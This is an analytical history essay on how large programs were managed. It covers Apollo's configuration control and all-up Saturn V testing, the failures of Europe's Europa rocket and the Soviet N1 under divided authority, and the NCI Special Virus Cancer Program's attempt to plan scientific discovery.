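Mueller came from Space Technology Laboratories, the company that grew out of Ramo-Wooldridge's missile work, and had worked on Atlas, Titan and Minuteman. He thought the centers were too independent and did not talk to headquarters regularly enough, so he created the same five offices in Washington and in the program offices at the centers. One handled budgets, schedules and configuration control, and the other four handled systems engineering, testing, reliability and quality, and flight operations. People called them "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials.

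Mueller's offices connected people doing the same job in different places. A test manager in Alabama could now call the test manager in Washington, who understood the problem. Formal orders still went through the director of each center, but information no longer had to. Von Braun's notes, by contrast, had spread information well inside one center.

Many of the people who made the new system work came from the Air Force, which transferred 42 officers to middle-management jobs at NASA in the autumn of 1964, about a dozen of them to Marshall. They knew configuration control and quality assurance from the missile programs. Johnson, in a passage that NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* quotes, credits Mueller with forcing the centers to strengthen project management, test more on the ground and report more thoroughly. He credits Phillips with introducing configuration control and regular project reviews throughout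 Apollo. Within two years, Johnson writes, Apollo went from "a loosely organized research team to a tightly run development organization", and even von Braun asked for "a little more flexibility".

NASA also supervised its contractors more closely. Marshall kept a resident manager at each major plant, with a small staff and authority to make certain decisions on the spot. Companies used to working for the Air Force disliked how much Marshall's engineers wanted to know, but Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, said that looser control had not always worked well. Mueller brought together the chief executives of the main contractors for briefings and visits to NASA's centers, and later said that Apollo could not have succeeded without this group.

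Some of the new paperwork probably helped in the way PERT's defenders say PERT did. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V at Marshall, made each of his offices write a plan of what it would do and how. His staff resented this and seldom looked at the plans afterward. But writing them made people think about how their work affected other offices, and most of the skeptics came to accept the plans. Rudolph also held very long monthly reviews.

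It's harder to show that the reforms made Apollo faster. They came as the program was moving from choosing a design to building it, and building suits a tighter organization anyway. Von Braun's notes show the most annoying problems easing during 1966. Better management could explain that, but so could engineers finishing the hard parts. The first Saturn V also flew twenty months late, in November 1967. When Mueller arrived, the flight was scheduled for March 1966.

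### Who could approve a change

Apollo had to apply configuration control across several companies and three centers that did not answer to one another. NASA matched the level of approval for a change to how far its effects would spread. Engineers would have waited weeks for permission to move a bracket if every change went to Washington, and parts would have stopped fitting together if each company decided for itself.

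| What the change affects | Who decides |
|---|---|
| One rocket stage | A board in the project office for that stage |
| Hardware on another stage | A board for the whole rocket |
| Another center's work | A panel of specialists from the centers |
| A matter on which the panel cannot agree | The Panel Review Board, chaired by the Apollo program director |

Suppose the company building the second stage wants to move a pump. If the move affects nothing outside the stage, the first board can approve it. If it means rerouting a cable that runs into the third stage, the board for the whole rocket has to consider it. If it would also make the astronauts' cabin shake more, it concerns Houston too, so it goes to a panel with members from both centers. Phillips would hear about it only if the panel could not agree.

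To use this system, engineers had to know in advance what else a change would affect. The panels relied on interface control documents, which contained drawings of each boundary and stated who was responsible for what on either side. Nobody could alter a document until all the parties had agreed. A contractor could therefore look up whom a change would affect and talk to them before proposing it.

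Marshall also kept its older working groups, each led by a senior laboratory specialist, which studied difficult interface problems and sent recommendations to the change boards. The groups were useful because experts could still follow a problem across company boundaries without having the power to order anyone to spend money on it.

### Testing the whole rocket at once

Under the 1963 schedule, which followed von Braun's usual practice, the first Saturn V would fly with a working first stage and inert upper stages, and the second would have two working stages. On November 1, 1963, two months into the job, Mueller sent the centers a teletype that replaced this plan with what he called "all-up" testing. The first Saturn V would have all three stages working and carry a complete spacecraft. Astronauts would first fly on the third Saturn V instead of the seventh. He wanted a response within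 ten days.

Von Braun's engineers were shocked. They had fired dozens of V-2s before that missile was ready for use, and many remembered the failures of their early American rockets. One of them asked how anybody could estimate the chance that a first stage would work on its first flight. Others worried about the second stage, which had a cluster of five engines burning liquid hydrogen. They expected to lose the first vehicle, which would eventually cost about $180 million including the spacecraft. Mueller replied "So what?" when Rudolph later took him to a pair of scale models to show how much bigger and more complicated the Saturn V was than the Minuteman, on which the Air Force had already used the same approach.

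Mueller had technical as well as financial arguments, which von Braun recounts in his chapter of Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so upper stages ballasted with water would be much shorter than the real ones. The test rocket would then have the wrong shape and bend differently in flight. Engineers could fill the dummy stages with liquid hydrogen instead, but then they might as well burn it.

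A simple model shows how much time this approach can save. Suppose a rocket has three new stages, and each either works on its first firing or fails once, after which engineers fix it permanently. Adding one stage at a time takes three flights plus one for each failure, while testing all three together takes one flight plus one for each failure. If each stage has an 80 percent chance of working the first time, there will be 0.6 failures on average, so testing stage by stage takes an average of 3.6 flights and Mueller's method takes 1.6. Even if all three stages fail once, his method takes four flights instead of six.

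The engineers worried about things the model leaves out. If the first stage explodes under two working stages and a spacecraft, the program loses far more hardware than if it explodes under tanks of water. The chance that everything works on the first flight is only about 51 percent (0.8³), and a failure may be harder to diagnose with many new parts aboard. The method therefore makes sense only when ground tests have already found most of the faults and the time saved is worth more than the extra hardware at risk.

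Von Braun replied on November 8 that he saw no fundamental obstacle, although he wanted a fallback plan. He told Mueller that his team was solidly behind the idea. That wasn't quite true, because doubts continued at Marshall and von Braun shared some of them. Rees later explained that the old plan would also have required workers to rebuild parts of the launch site for every flight.

The first Saturn V, which flew as Apollo 4, was difficult to prepare for launch. In March 1967 NASA had a list of 1,200 problems. In June North American found some 80 flaws in the welds of one second stage and then similar flaws in the second stage of the assembled rocket, so workers had to take the rocket apart. A countdown rehearsal that should have taken about a week took three. But the flight on November 9 went almost perfectly. All three stages worked, the third restarted in orbit, and the command module,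 the astronauts' cabin, survived a simulated return from the Moon. Von Braun told Rudolph afterward that he had not believed such a flight was possible on the first try.

One good flight was weak evidence that the rocket was reliable, as the next flight showed. On April 4, 1968, Apollo 6 shook violently along its length near the end of the first stage's burn. During the second stage's burn, a fuel line on one engine broke and the engine shut down. A signal meant to close a valve on that engine went to a second engine instead and shut it down too, an interface mistake of the kind the documents were supposed to prevent. The third stage then failed to restart because the same kind of line had broken there.

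Engineers had tested the lines on the ground at high pressures and vibrations without breaking them. When they later pumped liquid hydrogen through eight lines in a vacuum chamber, all eight failed within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, the cold had liquefied some of the surrounding air, which got trapped around the line and damped its vibration. This could not happen in space, where there was no air. The first flight under the old plan would have had inert upper stages, so it could not have found this fault. Apollo 4 had not found it either, even with all its stages working.

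NASA fixed the line and the shaking, demonstrated both fixes in ground tests that August, and put astronauts on the next Saturn V. The lunar lander was behind schedule, so George Low, who managed the spacecraft in Houston, proposed sending the crew around the Moon without it. The crew made that flight at Christmas 1968. The sixth Saturn V carried the crew that landed in July 1969.

Von Braun wrote that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision. His opinion deserves some weight because he had doubted the idea. As he remembered it, the old plan would have reached the Moon on about the seventeenth flight. NASA launched a Saturn V roughly every two months in the first half of 1969, and even at that pace, eleven more flights would have delayed the landing until about May 1971. This estimate relies on von Braun's memory, and NASA might have shortened the old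 plan as it gained confidence. But it would have had to drop more than half of the extra flights to land before 1970.

### The fire of January 1967

On January 27, 1967, astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside the Apollo 1 spacecraft. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire started, and all three died before anyone could open the hatch. Mueller had been in charge for more than three years by then, so anyone who credits his reforms with the Moon landing also has to explain the fire.

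Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, calls the Apollo 1 fire a failure to anticipate a known hazard. Fires in other pure-oxygen chambers had already killed people. Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft program before George Low, recalled losing patience in a discussion before the fire and saying "there's no way there's going to be a fire in that spacecraft" without a spark or a cigarette. The astronaut Frank Borman said none of them had seriously considered the possibility of a fire in the spacecraft.

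Phillips had known for over a year that the contractor was in trouble. In late 1965 he led a review of North American, which was building both the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage. The review's report, which NASA has since published, describes the company's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo needed. Phillips sent his findings to the company's president, Leland Atwood, on December 19, 1965, and Mueller wrote to him separately. According to a note NASA published with the letter, Webb apparently did not know the report existed.

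The U.S. Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences examined the fire, NASA's management of Apollo and the contractor's performance, and learned of Phillips's review during its hearings. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says that the review had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had not kept Congress fully informed, as the law required it to. This was bad for Webb, who had spent six years persuading Congress to trust NASA.

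The episode shows that Mueller's matching offices, which moved news quickly between Washington and the centers, did not ensure that it went above Mueller. Webb's personal consultants, whom he called "scouts", also traveled around NASA and its contractors to give him early warning of problems, but they apparently did not tell him about this one.

NASA's official review board could not determine exactly what had started the fire, though it suspected an electrical fault. It criticized the amount of flammable material in the cabin, the lack of any quick way out, and poor design and workmanship. It also found that engineers had issued 623 change orders after North American delivered the spacecraft, and that 22 recent ones were missing from the configuration records when the fire broke out. The Air Force had had similar trouble with Atlas a decade earlier.

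Johnson notes that the investigators found nothing wrong with Apollo's basic management organization. The missing records don't contradict this, since a sound procedure can fail when people are in a hurry. But better records would not have fixed another limitation of configuration control, which is that a change board reviews only proposals to change the baseline. Pure oxygen had been used in Mercury and Gemini and was part of Apollo's approved design, so nobody had to ask to keep it. An engineer who wanted to replace it would have had to justify the added weight and delay.

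Webb's political work may also have made it harder to discuss danger. Jones reports that an early study by Shea's team predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped calculating them. Jones blames this decision for dangerous choices in the later space shuttle. The decision is less clearly a cause of the fire, because engineers who dismissed the possibility of fire would probably have left it out of their calculations too. The prediction turned out to be far too pessimistic, which Jones attributes to Apollo's intense effort to reduce risk.

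After the fire, NASA used less flammable materials in the cabin, gave crews a faster way out and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. Low replaced Shea in April 1967 and began chairing a weekly board that had to approve every change to the spacecraft. By his count, the board considered 1,697 changes before the first landing and approved 1,341 of them, or 79 percent. In June 1967, headquarters ordered that the first Saturn V receive only changes "mandatory for safety or mission success".

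Tighter control could have discouraged engineers from reporting problems, but Jones describes the opposite, with anyone free to challenge a design at any time. Apollo's managers seem to have become stricter about making changes and more willing to hear that a change was necessary. Strict change control is standard systems management, but openness to problems depends more on how managers respond when an engineer brings them bad news.

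### Was systems management the secret?

Johnson says that configuration control was central to Apollo's management system and has remained central to NASA since. Because Apollo had to join parts from thousands of companies, it surely needed some procedure like this. But Apollo also had several advantages that Mueller and Phillips did little to create.

One was a head start on the rocket. In April 1957, von Braun's group began the studies that led to Saturn, according to a NASA chronology. In American Spacecraft's *Saturn the Giant*, he recalls that the first Saturn was only five months from its first launch when Kennedy announced the goal in 1961. That rocket was much smaller than the Saturn V, but it gave the engineers experience with clusters of large engines. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*, Mueller chose all-up testing partly because of four successful flights of this earlier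 rocket.

The Saturn V also had generous margins. Marshall's engineers first designed its lowest stage for four engines, mounted at the ends of two crossbeams that were much heavier than necessary. When the spacecraft grew, they could add a fifth engine where the beams crossed, without much redesign. Milton Rosen, a NASA engineer who argued for the fifth engine, later said that conservative design had saved Apollo. A more efficient design might have left no room for the spacecraft to get heavier, and no change board could have created that room later.

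Von Braun attributed the rocket's reliability mainly to backup parts and to careful testing under conditions somewhat worse than engineers expected in flight. Each first-stage engine ran for an average of 650 seconds on the ground before flight, where it had to run for about 150 seconds. Von Braun wanted the whole rocket to be at least 99 percent reliable and gave 0.9999998 as an example of the reliability of a single part. If 50,000 essential parts are each that reliable and fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.9999998 to the power of 50,000, or almost exactly 99 percent. If each part's reliability is 0.999999 instead, the chance falls to 95 percent.

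Testing like this is expensive. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, Apollo received more than $2.5 billion in 1965 and over $3 billion in each of the next few years. But plentiful money can't be the whole explanation. Mueller adopted all-up testing partly because he was short of money, and with a larger budget NASA might have kept the slower plan and missed the deadline.

The fixed goal also helped Apollo's change boards decide which changes were worth their cost and delay. A board can do this only if its members agree on what the machine is for, and Apollo's boards could ask whether a change would help land people on the Moon and bring them home before 1970. The goal made it possible to judge the budget, too. A 1969 article in *Fortune*, summarized in NASA's *General Works*, reported that Apollo was about to succeed at very close to its projected cost. That fits Johnson's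 view that systems management makes costs predictable, but a generous original projection would have had the same result.

Mueller's decision to test the whole rocket at once is the best evidence that management made a difference. It probably saved more than a year, and it required a leader who could overrule experienced engineers and was willing to take the blame. But it was one man's technical judgment, formed on earlier missile programs, and boards and panels would not have produced it. It therefore supports giving a leader authority more than it supports systems management. The same decision by someone who understood rockets less well could have been a disaster.

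Apollo's reputation for good management also began before anyone could know whether Apollo deserved it. Webb and Dryden won the 1965 Collier Trophy, a major aerospace award, for managing a large research institution effectively. That same year, Phillips found North American's programs in poor shape. By the mid-1960s, before any astronaut had flown in an Apollo spacecraft, Webb was already asking why the government could not do for social problems what it was doing in space (Launius 2008, *Managing the Unmanageable*).

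## Two space programs without central authority

Apollo's managers could end a dispute between two companies or two NASA centers by ruling on it. In the same decade, Western Europe and the Soviet Union each tried to build a large rocket without anyone in the program who could do that. Both rockets failed on July 3, 1969. The third stage of Europe's Europa rocket destroyed itself as it separated, and the second N1, which the Soviet Union was building to send cosmonauts to the Moon, fell back onto its launch pad.

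### A rocket in pieces

Europa grew out of Blue Streak, a missile that British companies had based on the American Atlas. The British government canceled the missile in April 1960 because it took too long to prepare for launch. By then it had spent about £65 million on it. According to *The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993), ministers hoped to save some of that investment by turning Blue Streak into the first stage of a European satellite launcher. They also hoped the launcher would help Britain join the Common Market.

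In March 1962 seven countries signed a convention creating ELDO, the European launcher organization. Britain would supply the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy would build test satellites, Belgium a ground guidance station, and the Netherlands the equipment for receiving measurements from the rocket in flight. Australia provided the launch site.

The convention let each government place the contracts for its own share of the work, by its own procedures and at ELDO's expense. ELDO's secretariat could place a contract only if the government of the country doing the work agreed. A practical reason for this was that Britain and France already had companies working on their stages and had to keep those teams going until the convention came into force, so they carried on managing them.

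But the arrangement gave governments little reason to control costs. West Germany paid about 22 percent of ELDO's budget, so if a German company spent an extra million dollars, the German government paid only about $220,000 of it. Hermann Bondi, who later ran Europe's space science organization, called ELDO "a perfect machinery" for escalating costs. The planned cost rose from $196 million in 1961 to $626 million in 1966 (Krige and Russo, *A History of the European Space Agency*, 2000), although the later figure included extra motors, better guidance and a new launch site in French Guiana.

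Johnson adds that each country wanted to learn its neighbors' technology while protecting its own, so governments gave the secretariat as little as possible of the data it needed to join the stages. Khan, in a student review of the book, complains that Johnson sometimes draws unsupported conclusions about people's motives. But the secretariat had no power to demand the data, whatever the governments' motives were.

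In 1961 the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi warned that it would be hard to match three stages and a satellite from four different countries, and that disputes would follow if they did not fit. His warning is better evidence than most explanations of ELDO's failure because he gave it before anything had flown. But he opposed Italian membership and preferred a national program with NASA's help, so he was not a neutral observer.

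### Stages that worked alone

| Flights | Dates | What flew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | June 1964 to March 1965 | First stage alone | Worked, though the first flight ended six seconds early |
| 4–5 | May and November 1966 | First stage with dummy upper stages | Fourth flight cut short, probably unnecessarily; fifth succeeded |
| 6–10 | 1967 to June 1970 | Two or three working stages | All failed |
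| 11 | November 1971 | Europa 2, an enlarged version | Exploded |

Johnson finds that every flight with more than one stage failed, all but one because of interface problems. His count evidently leaves out the flights with dummy upper stages.

Some of the problems were electrical. When one stage drops away from the next, signals have to fire the separating charges, operate the valves and start the next engine in the right order. On Europa, the signals at separation caused complex interactions between the electrical systems of the British and French stages, which led to a failure. Each country could have tested its own circuits thoroughly without finding the problem.

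In a simpler example, the connecting rings between the German third stage and the Italian satellite on top of it did not match. An agreed drawing of the boundary, like those Apollo's interface panels used, would have prevented the mismatch at almost no cost.

The tenth flight, in June 1970, came close to success. A plug carrying the signal to release the satellite's protective fairing shook loose, and the German engine lost thrust near the end of its burn. ELDO considered both faults minor and canceled the next test flight to save money. Jean-Pierre Morin, who followed the program for the French space agency, CNES, describes these events in a collection of memoirs from the agency's association of former staff (Association Amicale des Anciens du CNES, 2021). He blames interfaces for all the failures up to that point. But an engine losing thrust looks more like a fault inside one stage, so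 people may have blamed interfaces too freely.

The cause of the eleventh flight's failure is clearer. Someone had left out a grounding strap, a braided metal strip that should have carried static electricity from the fairing into the body of the rocket. Charge built up on the fairing and jumped to the guidance equipment and the computer, and the rocket broke up after about two and a half minutes. Badenoch's *Europe goes up with a bang* reports that the inquiry blamed the way the parts were joined rather than the parts themselves. The British company Marconi had supplied guidance units without explaining them, and the German team that installed them did not know how they worked and took no responsibility for them.

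Europa seems to have done worse than an ordinary new rocket, although new rockets often fail and some of this could have been bad luck. Early American missiles failed 40 to 60 percent of the time, and at those rates the chance of six failures in a row is between 0.4 and 5 percent (0.4⁶ and 0.6⁶). The true chance was probably higher, because an unfixed fault can ruin more than one flight.

### Methods without the power to enforce them

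ELDO tried to improve its management in 1966 by appointing project directors and starting to set up an Industrial Integrating Group to help make the stages work together. Johnson says the group could not overcome the communication problems, and that ELDO could not apply American methods consistently because it lacked authority. ELDO had nobody like Phillips who could settle a dispute, so its staff had to persuade the governments.

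Those governments struggled to reach decisions. In January 1965 France proposed abandoning Europa's upper stages and going straight to a more advanced rocket. Most members of a working group rejected the idea and suggested saving money by leaving out the French stage instead. The French members refused, and ELDO carried on with the original design. In June 1966 Britain announced that it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments. It stayed after its partners agreed to cut its share of the costs from 39 to 27 percent.

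Besides lacking a central authority, ELDO's members disagreed about what the rocket was for. ELDO's convention did not specify any missions. The designers had planned for a satellite of about a ton in low orbit, but by the mid-1960s the most promising customers wanted communications satellites in a much higher orbit. Even a strong director would have lacked the fixed goal that guided Apollo's change boards.

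The member states also differed in experience. Britain and France knew how to supervise rocket contracts, but De Maria reports that other members passed their companies' requirements on to the central office without checking them.

### ESRO and Ariane

The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built scientific satellites, is a closer comparison for ELDO than Apollo is, because many of the same governments founded it at about the same time. But ESRO's convention gave it clear scientific aims and the power to place its own contracts. Its director general was a real chief executive, and its staff could not take instructions from their governments.

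ESRO also learned directly from NASA. According to Johnson, the American project manager's first letter to his European counterpart included a request to start work immediately on the interface between the European satellite and the American rocket. In Khan's summary, Johnson found that ESRO's spacecraft worked extremely well because of organized planning and because NASA helped ESRO adopt its management methods.

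So European countries could run a joint space program successfully without Apollo's money or a presidential deadline. But ESRO did not have to develop a large rocket, and experienced Americans helped it with the boundary between satellite and launcher. It also had failures. Krige and Russo describe how it gave up its first major project, a large astronomical satellite, after scientists quarrelled over the design and costs rose.

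In May 1975 ESRO and ELDO merged to form the European Space Agency (ESA). Roy Gibson, its first head, told SpaceNews that ESA "would have had a hard time coming into being" without ESRO. Johnson considers NASA's methods, adapted to European conditions, a key reason for ESA's later success.

ESA's new rocket, Ariane, was managed very differently from Europa. France offered to pay 60 percent of the cost, plus any overrun beyond a margin of 20 percent, if CNES directed the program, so the country in charge would pay for its own mistakes. CNES made one company, Aérospatiale, the "industrial architect", with full authority over the technical specifications. The first Ariane flew successfully on December 24, 1979. Roland Deschamps, who led the original design study, recalls in the Association Amicale des Anciens du CNES collection that development stayed within its initial budget.

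The change from Europa to Ariane is better evidence for central authority than the contrast between Europa and Apollo, because much more stayed the same. Several of the same countries took part, and engineers adapted ELDO's launch site in French Guiana for Ariane. CNES hired much of the team that had been designing ELDO's next rocket, Europa 3, and put the team's leader, Yves Sillard, in charge of Ariane.

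Ariane was also designed to be easier to build than Europa 3. André Lebeau, the head of programs at CNES, wanted a 90 percent chance of success and did not mind if the design was crude. Ariane's second stage used the same type of engine as the first, and its small hydrogen-fueled third stage used a pump that French engineers had already developed. By then Europe also had years of experience with rockets, including failures.

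ELDO had learned from those failures as well. For Europa 3, its members let it place contracts directly and put one team in charge of the engineering, schedule and cost. But they canceled the rocket before it flew, so nobody knows whether a reformed ELDO would have succeeded.

### The Soviet race to the Moon

The Soviet government had far more power over its engineers than NASA had over American companies. But its space program consisted of rival design bureaus, whose chief designers could appeal to different patrons in the leadership. The bureaus built competing hardware as well as designing it, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The country's leaders, advised by the Academy of Sciences, decided much later which craft would fly, and this made it hard to agree on a single plan for reaching the Moon.

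Groves had also paid for rival methods in the Manhattan Project, but he controlled all of them and could make them work together. A Soviet chief designer, by contrast, had good reason to want a rival's project to fail.

The N1 suffered from one of these rivalries. Sergei Korolev, its chief designer, wanted engines from Valentin Glushko, who had more experience with large rockets than anyone else in the country. Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* recounts that Glushko proposed toxic propellants, Korolev refused to use them, and neither would give way. Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau, and Glushko began campaigning against the N1. He also allied with Vladimir Chelomei, a designer who wanted to take over some of Korolev's work.

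In 1962, NASA chose how it would reach the Moon. Korolev was still appealing to the leadership for a landing program in September 1963, according to Astronautix, an online encyclopedia of spaceflight. Encyclopedia.pub dates the start of development of the N1 lunar system to October 1965, almost four years after work on the Saturn V began. Korolev died in 1966, and Vasily Mishin took over.

### Four launches and no full first-stage test

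The N1's first stage had thirty engines, compared with five on the Saturn V. If each engine works 99 percent of the time, all five work on 95 percent of flights, but all thirty work on only 74 percent. The N1 was designed to keep flying after losing a few engines, which made individual failures less serious. But engineers also had to know how thirty engines would affect one another's vibration, fuel supply and wiring, and they could not learn that by firing engines one at a time.

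Soviet engineers never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground. Apollo11Space's *What Went Wrong with the Soviet N1 Moon Rocket* points out that the stages had to travel thousands of kilometers by rail, so they couldn't be fully tested before they reached the launch site. This doesn't explain why nobody built a test stand there, although a stand would presumably have taken time and money that the program lacked.

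The first N1 flew on February 21, 1969, and failed 68.7 seconds after liftoff, RussianSpaceWeb reports. A fire had broken out in the first stage. The second launch, on July 3, damaged the pad, and launches in June 1971 and November 1972 also failed. Mueller had also flown a complete, untried Saturn V, but only after ground tests had found many of its faults, whereas the Soviet engineers had to look for the N1's faults in flight.

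The government canceled the Moon program in May 1974, with a fifth N1 nearly finished. Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025) argues that the design could have succeeded with more time and money. That is possible, since Atlas also failed repeatedly before it became reliable. Four failures in a row also aren't very surprising for a new rocket. At the failure rates of early American missiles, the chance of four straight failures is between 3 and 13 percent.

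The N1 is therefore weaker evidence about organization than Europa. Astronautix lists its late start and its lack of money and priority alongside the struggles between designers. Any one of these might have lost the race, and a well-organized program that skipped the first-stage test could have lost rockets in the same way. Divided authority seems to have caused some of the delay, because the leadership took so long to choose a plan. The quarrel with Glushko also left Korolev without the most experienced engine builder. A single leader could have ended that quarrel, though perhaps by choosing the worse engine.

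### Parts that did not fit

Both programs had plenty of ideas. Soviet designers proposed more rockets and spacecraft than the country could afford to finish. ELDO's members kept proposing better versions of Europa before the first one worked. West Germany had no rocket program of its own in 1960, but by the end of 1963 it had successfully test-fired the main engine for its stage of Europa.

The lack of central authority did the clearest damage at the boundaries between organizations, where a ring had the wrong diameter or nobody was responsible for understanding a guidance unit. The Soviet program also had trouble choosing among good ideas. A leader with authority can help with both problems, by making two teams work from the same drawing or by ending an argument about propellants.

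It is hard to tell from Europa or the N1 whether a stronger leader would have helped people who did not yet know what to build. By the 1960s engineers in several countries understood how a multistage rocket worked, and the Europeans could draw heavily on Blue Streak and Atlas. These programs might therefore not have run short of ideas even if central authority does matter for discovery.

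## The Special Virus Cancer Program and the attempt to plan discovery

In the early 1960s nobody knew whether viruses caused cancer in people. In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) set out to find such viruses and develop vaccines against them, using planning methods adapted from missile programs. NCI called the effort the Special Virus Leukemia Program until 1969 and then the Special Virus Cancer Program.

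### Why NCI expected to find a virus

In 1911 the pathologist Peyton Rous reported that he could give healthy chickens cancer with liquid from a ground-up tumor, even after filtering out everything as large as a bacterium. Most cancer researchers ignored viruses until the 1950s, when several groups confirmed that a virus caused leukemia in mice. Others soon found more animal tumor viruses, and some scientists began to hope for a human vaccine. Carl Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* describes this change. Baker helped plan the program and later ran NCI, so his account is detailed but not neutral.

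Kenneth Endicott, who became NCI's director in 1960, thought many cancer problems needed larger, better-planned efforts than grants to individual scientists could support. In 1962 he set up a task force on human cancer viruses. At its first meeting, Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute warned against suggesting that there was a satisfactory systematic way to discover unknown things. He said scientific advances had come from individual effort. The chairman, Ray Bryan, answered that a program could at least free investigators from routine tasks such as screening specimens.

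In July 1964 Endicott asked Congress for an extra $10 million. His evidence was that researchers using electron microscopes had seen particles resembling mouse leukemia virus in the blood plasma of 8 out of just over 50 children with leukemia, and in none of 86 healthy people. But the particles might not have been viruses, and even if they were, they might not have caused the leukemia.

That same month NCI's chief epidemiologist, Robert Miller, reported in a paper that studies of patients had found no convincing evidence that leukemia spread the way a virus does. Baker concedes that the program paid too little attention to this, though he thinks the rapid progress with animals made the mistake understandable.

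The historian Robin Scheffler, who wrote *A Contagious Cause* about the search, looked for a discovery that had persuaded people to spend so much and found none. He told the Cancer History Project that the program was like a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there".

### The convergence technique

After Congress approved the money, Endicott told Baker and Louis Carrese, an NCI planner, to plan the program. In September 1964 they shut themselves away for three weeks with the virologist Frank Rauscher and drew the whole effort as a network. Carrese and Baker later published the method in *The Convergence Technique* (1967), naming it for the way its lines of work converge on a target.

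The planners began with a written assumption that at least one kind of human leukemia could not start without a virus, and that the virus stayed in the patient. Their written objective was a vaccine or some other way to prevent leukemia. They then divided the work into four phases.

| Phase | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identify an unknown virus and get it to multiply in the laboratory |
| 2 | Produce large quantities of purified virus, and antibodies that react to it |
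| 3 | Show that the virus causes leukemia in people, and develop a vaccine |
| 4 | Test the vaccine in field trials |

Next they arranged projects in parallel rows, ordered by what they called research logic. An experiment that needed cells or results from another came later in the row. A matrix showed the people, materials, equipment and money each piece of work required.

The planners placed decision points between stages. For each one, they listed the criteria the program had to meet before moving on and the information needed to judge whether it had. Suppose a laboratory grows a promising virus from a patient's blood. The criteria might require that a second laboratory grow it too, and that tests rule out a known animal virus, before NCI pays a company to make it in bulk.

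Much of this resembled PERT, the scheduling method from Polaris. But Carrese and Baker avoided tight networks with a sharp completion time for each project, because research is too unpredictable to schedule that way. They therefore gave up PERT's main output, a calculated finishing date. In 1965 they added monitoring points, which they had developed for NCI's drug program. On paper, staff had to ask at each point whether the program's structure needed to change.

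A more important difference was that phases two to four of the cancer program had nothing to work on unless the first phase found a human leukemia virus, whereas a late Polaris motor only delayed the flight test.

### Many projects, one assumption

By the end of June 1965 NCI had signed 48 contracts, divided among eight working groups. The contracts were worth about $9.5 million, or 95 percent of what the program spent that year.

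| Working group | Contracts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leukemia in animals and its links to people | 10 | $2,279,000 |
| Developmental research | 11 | $2,164,000 |
| Production | 5 | $1,548,000 |
| Safe handling of dangerous viruses | 4 | $1,162,000 |
| Leukemia treatment | 8 | $1,116,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | 5 | $813,000 |
| Resources and logistics | 4 | $357,000 |
| Epidemiology | 1 | $31,000 |

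NCI had told Congress it would spend $1 million on epidemiology and related field work, which could have tested whether human leukemia behaved like an infection. The epidemiology group's only contract, in the last row, came to 0.3 percent of the program's spending. That figure understates the total effort, because NCI also paid for epidemiology from its regular budget. The program spent about fifty times as much on virus production as on that contract, although no one yet had a human cancer virus to produce.

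The Special Virus Cancer Program applied concurrency to research. Most of the parallel work depended on a much less certain assumption than Groves's uranium plants did, so adding projects could not reduce the main risk.

The second half of the assumption was also doubtful. The task force knew that some animal viruses, such as polyoma, could start a tumor and then become undetectable. If human leukemia worked that way, researchers could search patients for years without finding the virus that had caused the disease.

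NCI's planners had thought about failure. Endicott's 1962 instructions gave each task force a limited life, usually no more than three to five years. In 1963 the virus task force said that several years without success would not prove that there was no virus, but would call for a reevaluation. How far should such a failure lower one's confidence? If *p* is the initial probability that the virus exists, and *s* is the chance of finding it in any one year if it does, then after *n* unsuccessful years the probability that it exists is

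*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

Suppose *p* is 60 percent and the search fails for seven years. If a good search would have a 20 percent chance of success each year, confidence should fall to 24 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, confidence should fall only to 51 percent, and a believer can reasonably ask for more time.

NCI's early methods for finding viruses were poor. Its scientists could isolate virus from only a small fraction of mice in strains that develop leukemia naturally, so they missed most cases even in an animal where they knew what to look for. When a contractor checked 102 samples of cells and virus stocks from 16 laboratories, a quarter were contaminated. It was therefore sensible to improve the methods, but as long as they were poor, nobody could learn much from failure, and the program could continue without ever testing its assumption properly.

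### What the money bought

The program's budget grew from $10 million to $36 million in fiscal 1971 and $49 million in fiscal 1972, according to Wade's 1971 *Science* article, *Special Virus Cancer Program*. *Cancer research*, an IrishHealthPro article about Scheffler's book, puts NCI's spending on cancer viruses over 15 years at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars. That figure probably covers more than this program, because 15 years at the 1972 budget, roughly $290 million in 2017 dollars, would come to about $4.3 billion.

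In 1971 three teams with NCI contracts each announced a probable human cancer virus. Other NCI-funded laboratories soon decided that the first, from the M. D. Anderson institute in Houston, was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells. The second came from a team at the University of Southern California that had grown human cancer cells in cats, and rivals called it a cat virus. Scientists at Georgetown University announced the third in direct reaction to the second. None of the three was the human cancer virus that NCI wanted.

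The program had more success with animal viruses and laboratory materials. It helped raise the number of viruses known to cause cancer in animals to more than 100, and its contractors largely ruled out one suspected group, the adenoviruses, as a cause of human cancer. It also produced viruses, antibodies and cell cultures in bulk, although many virologists doubted that companies could make them well enough.

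These supplies mattered in 1970, when Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies a virus's RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Viruses that use it are now called retroviruses. The program's plan had not called for this discovery, and neither scientist had money from the program at the time. But it had supplied Baltimore with virus and had stocked the materials that scientists needed to follow up the discovery. Rauscher said the program afterward provided researchers with $4.5 million worth of virus for studying the enzyme.

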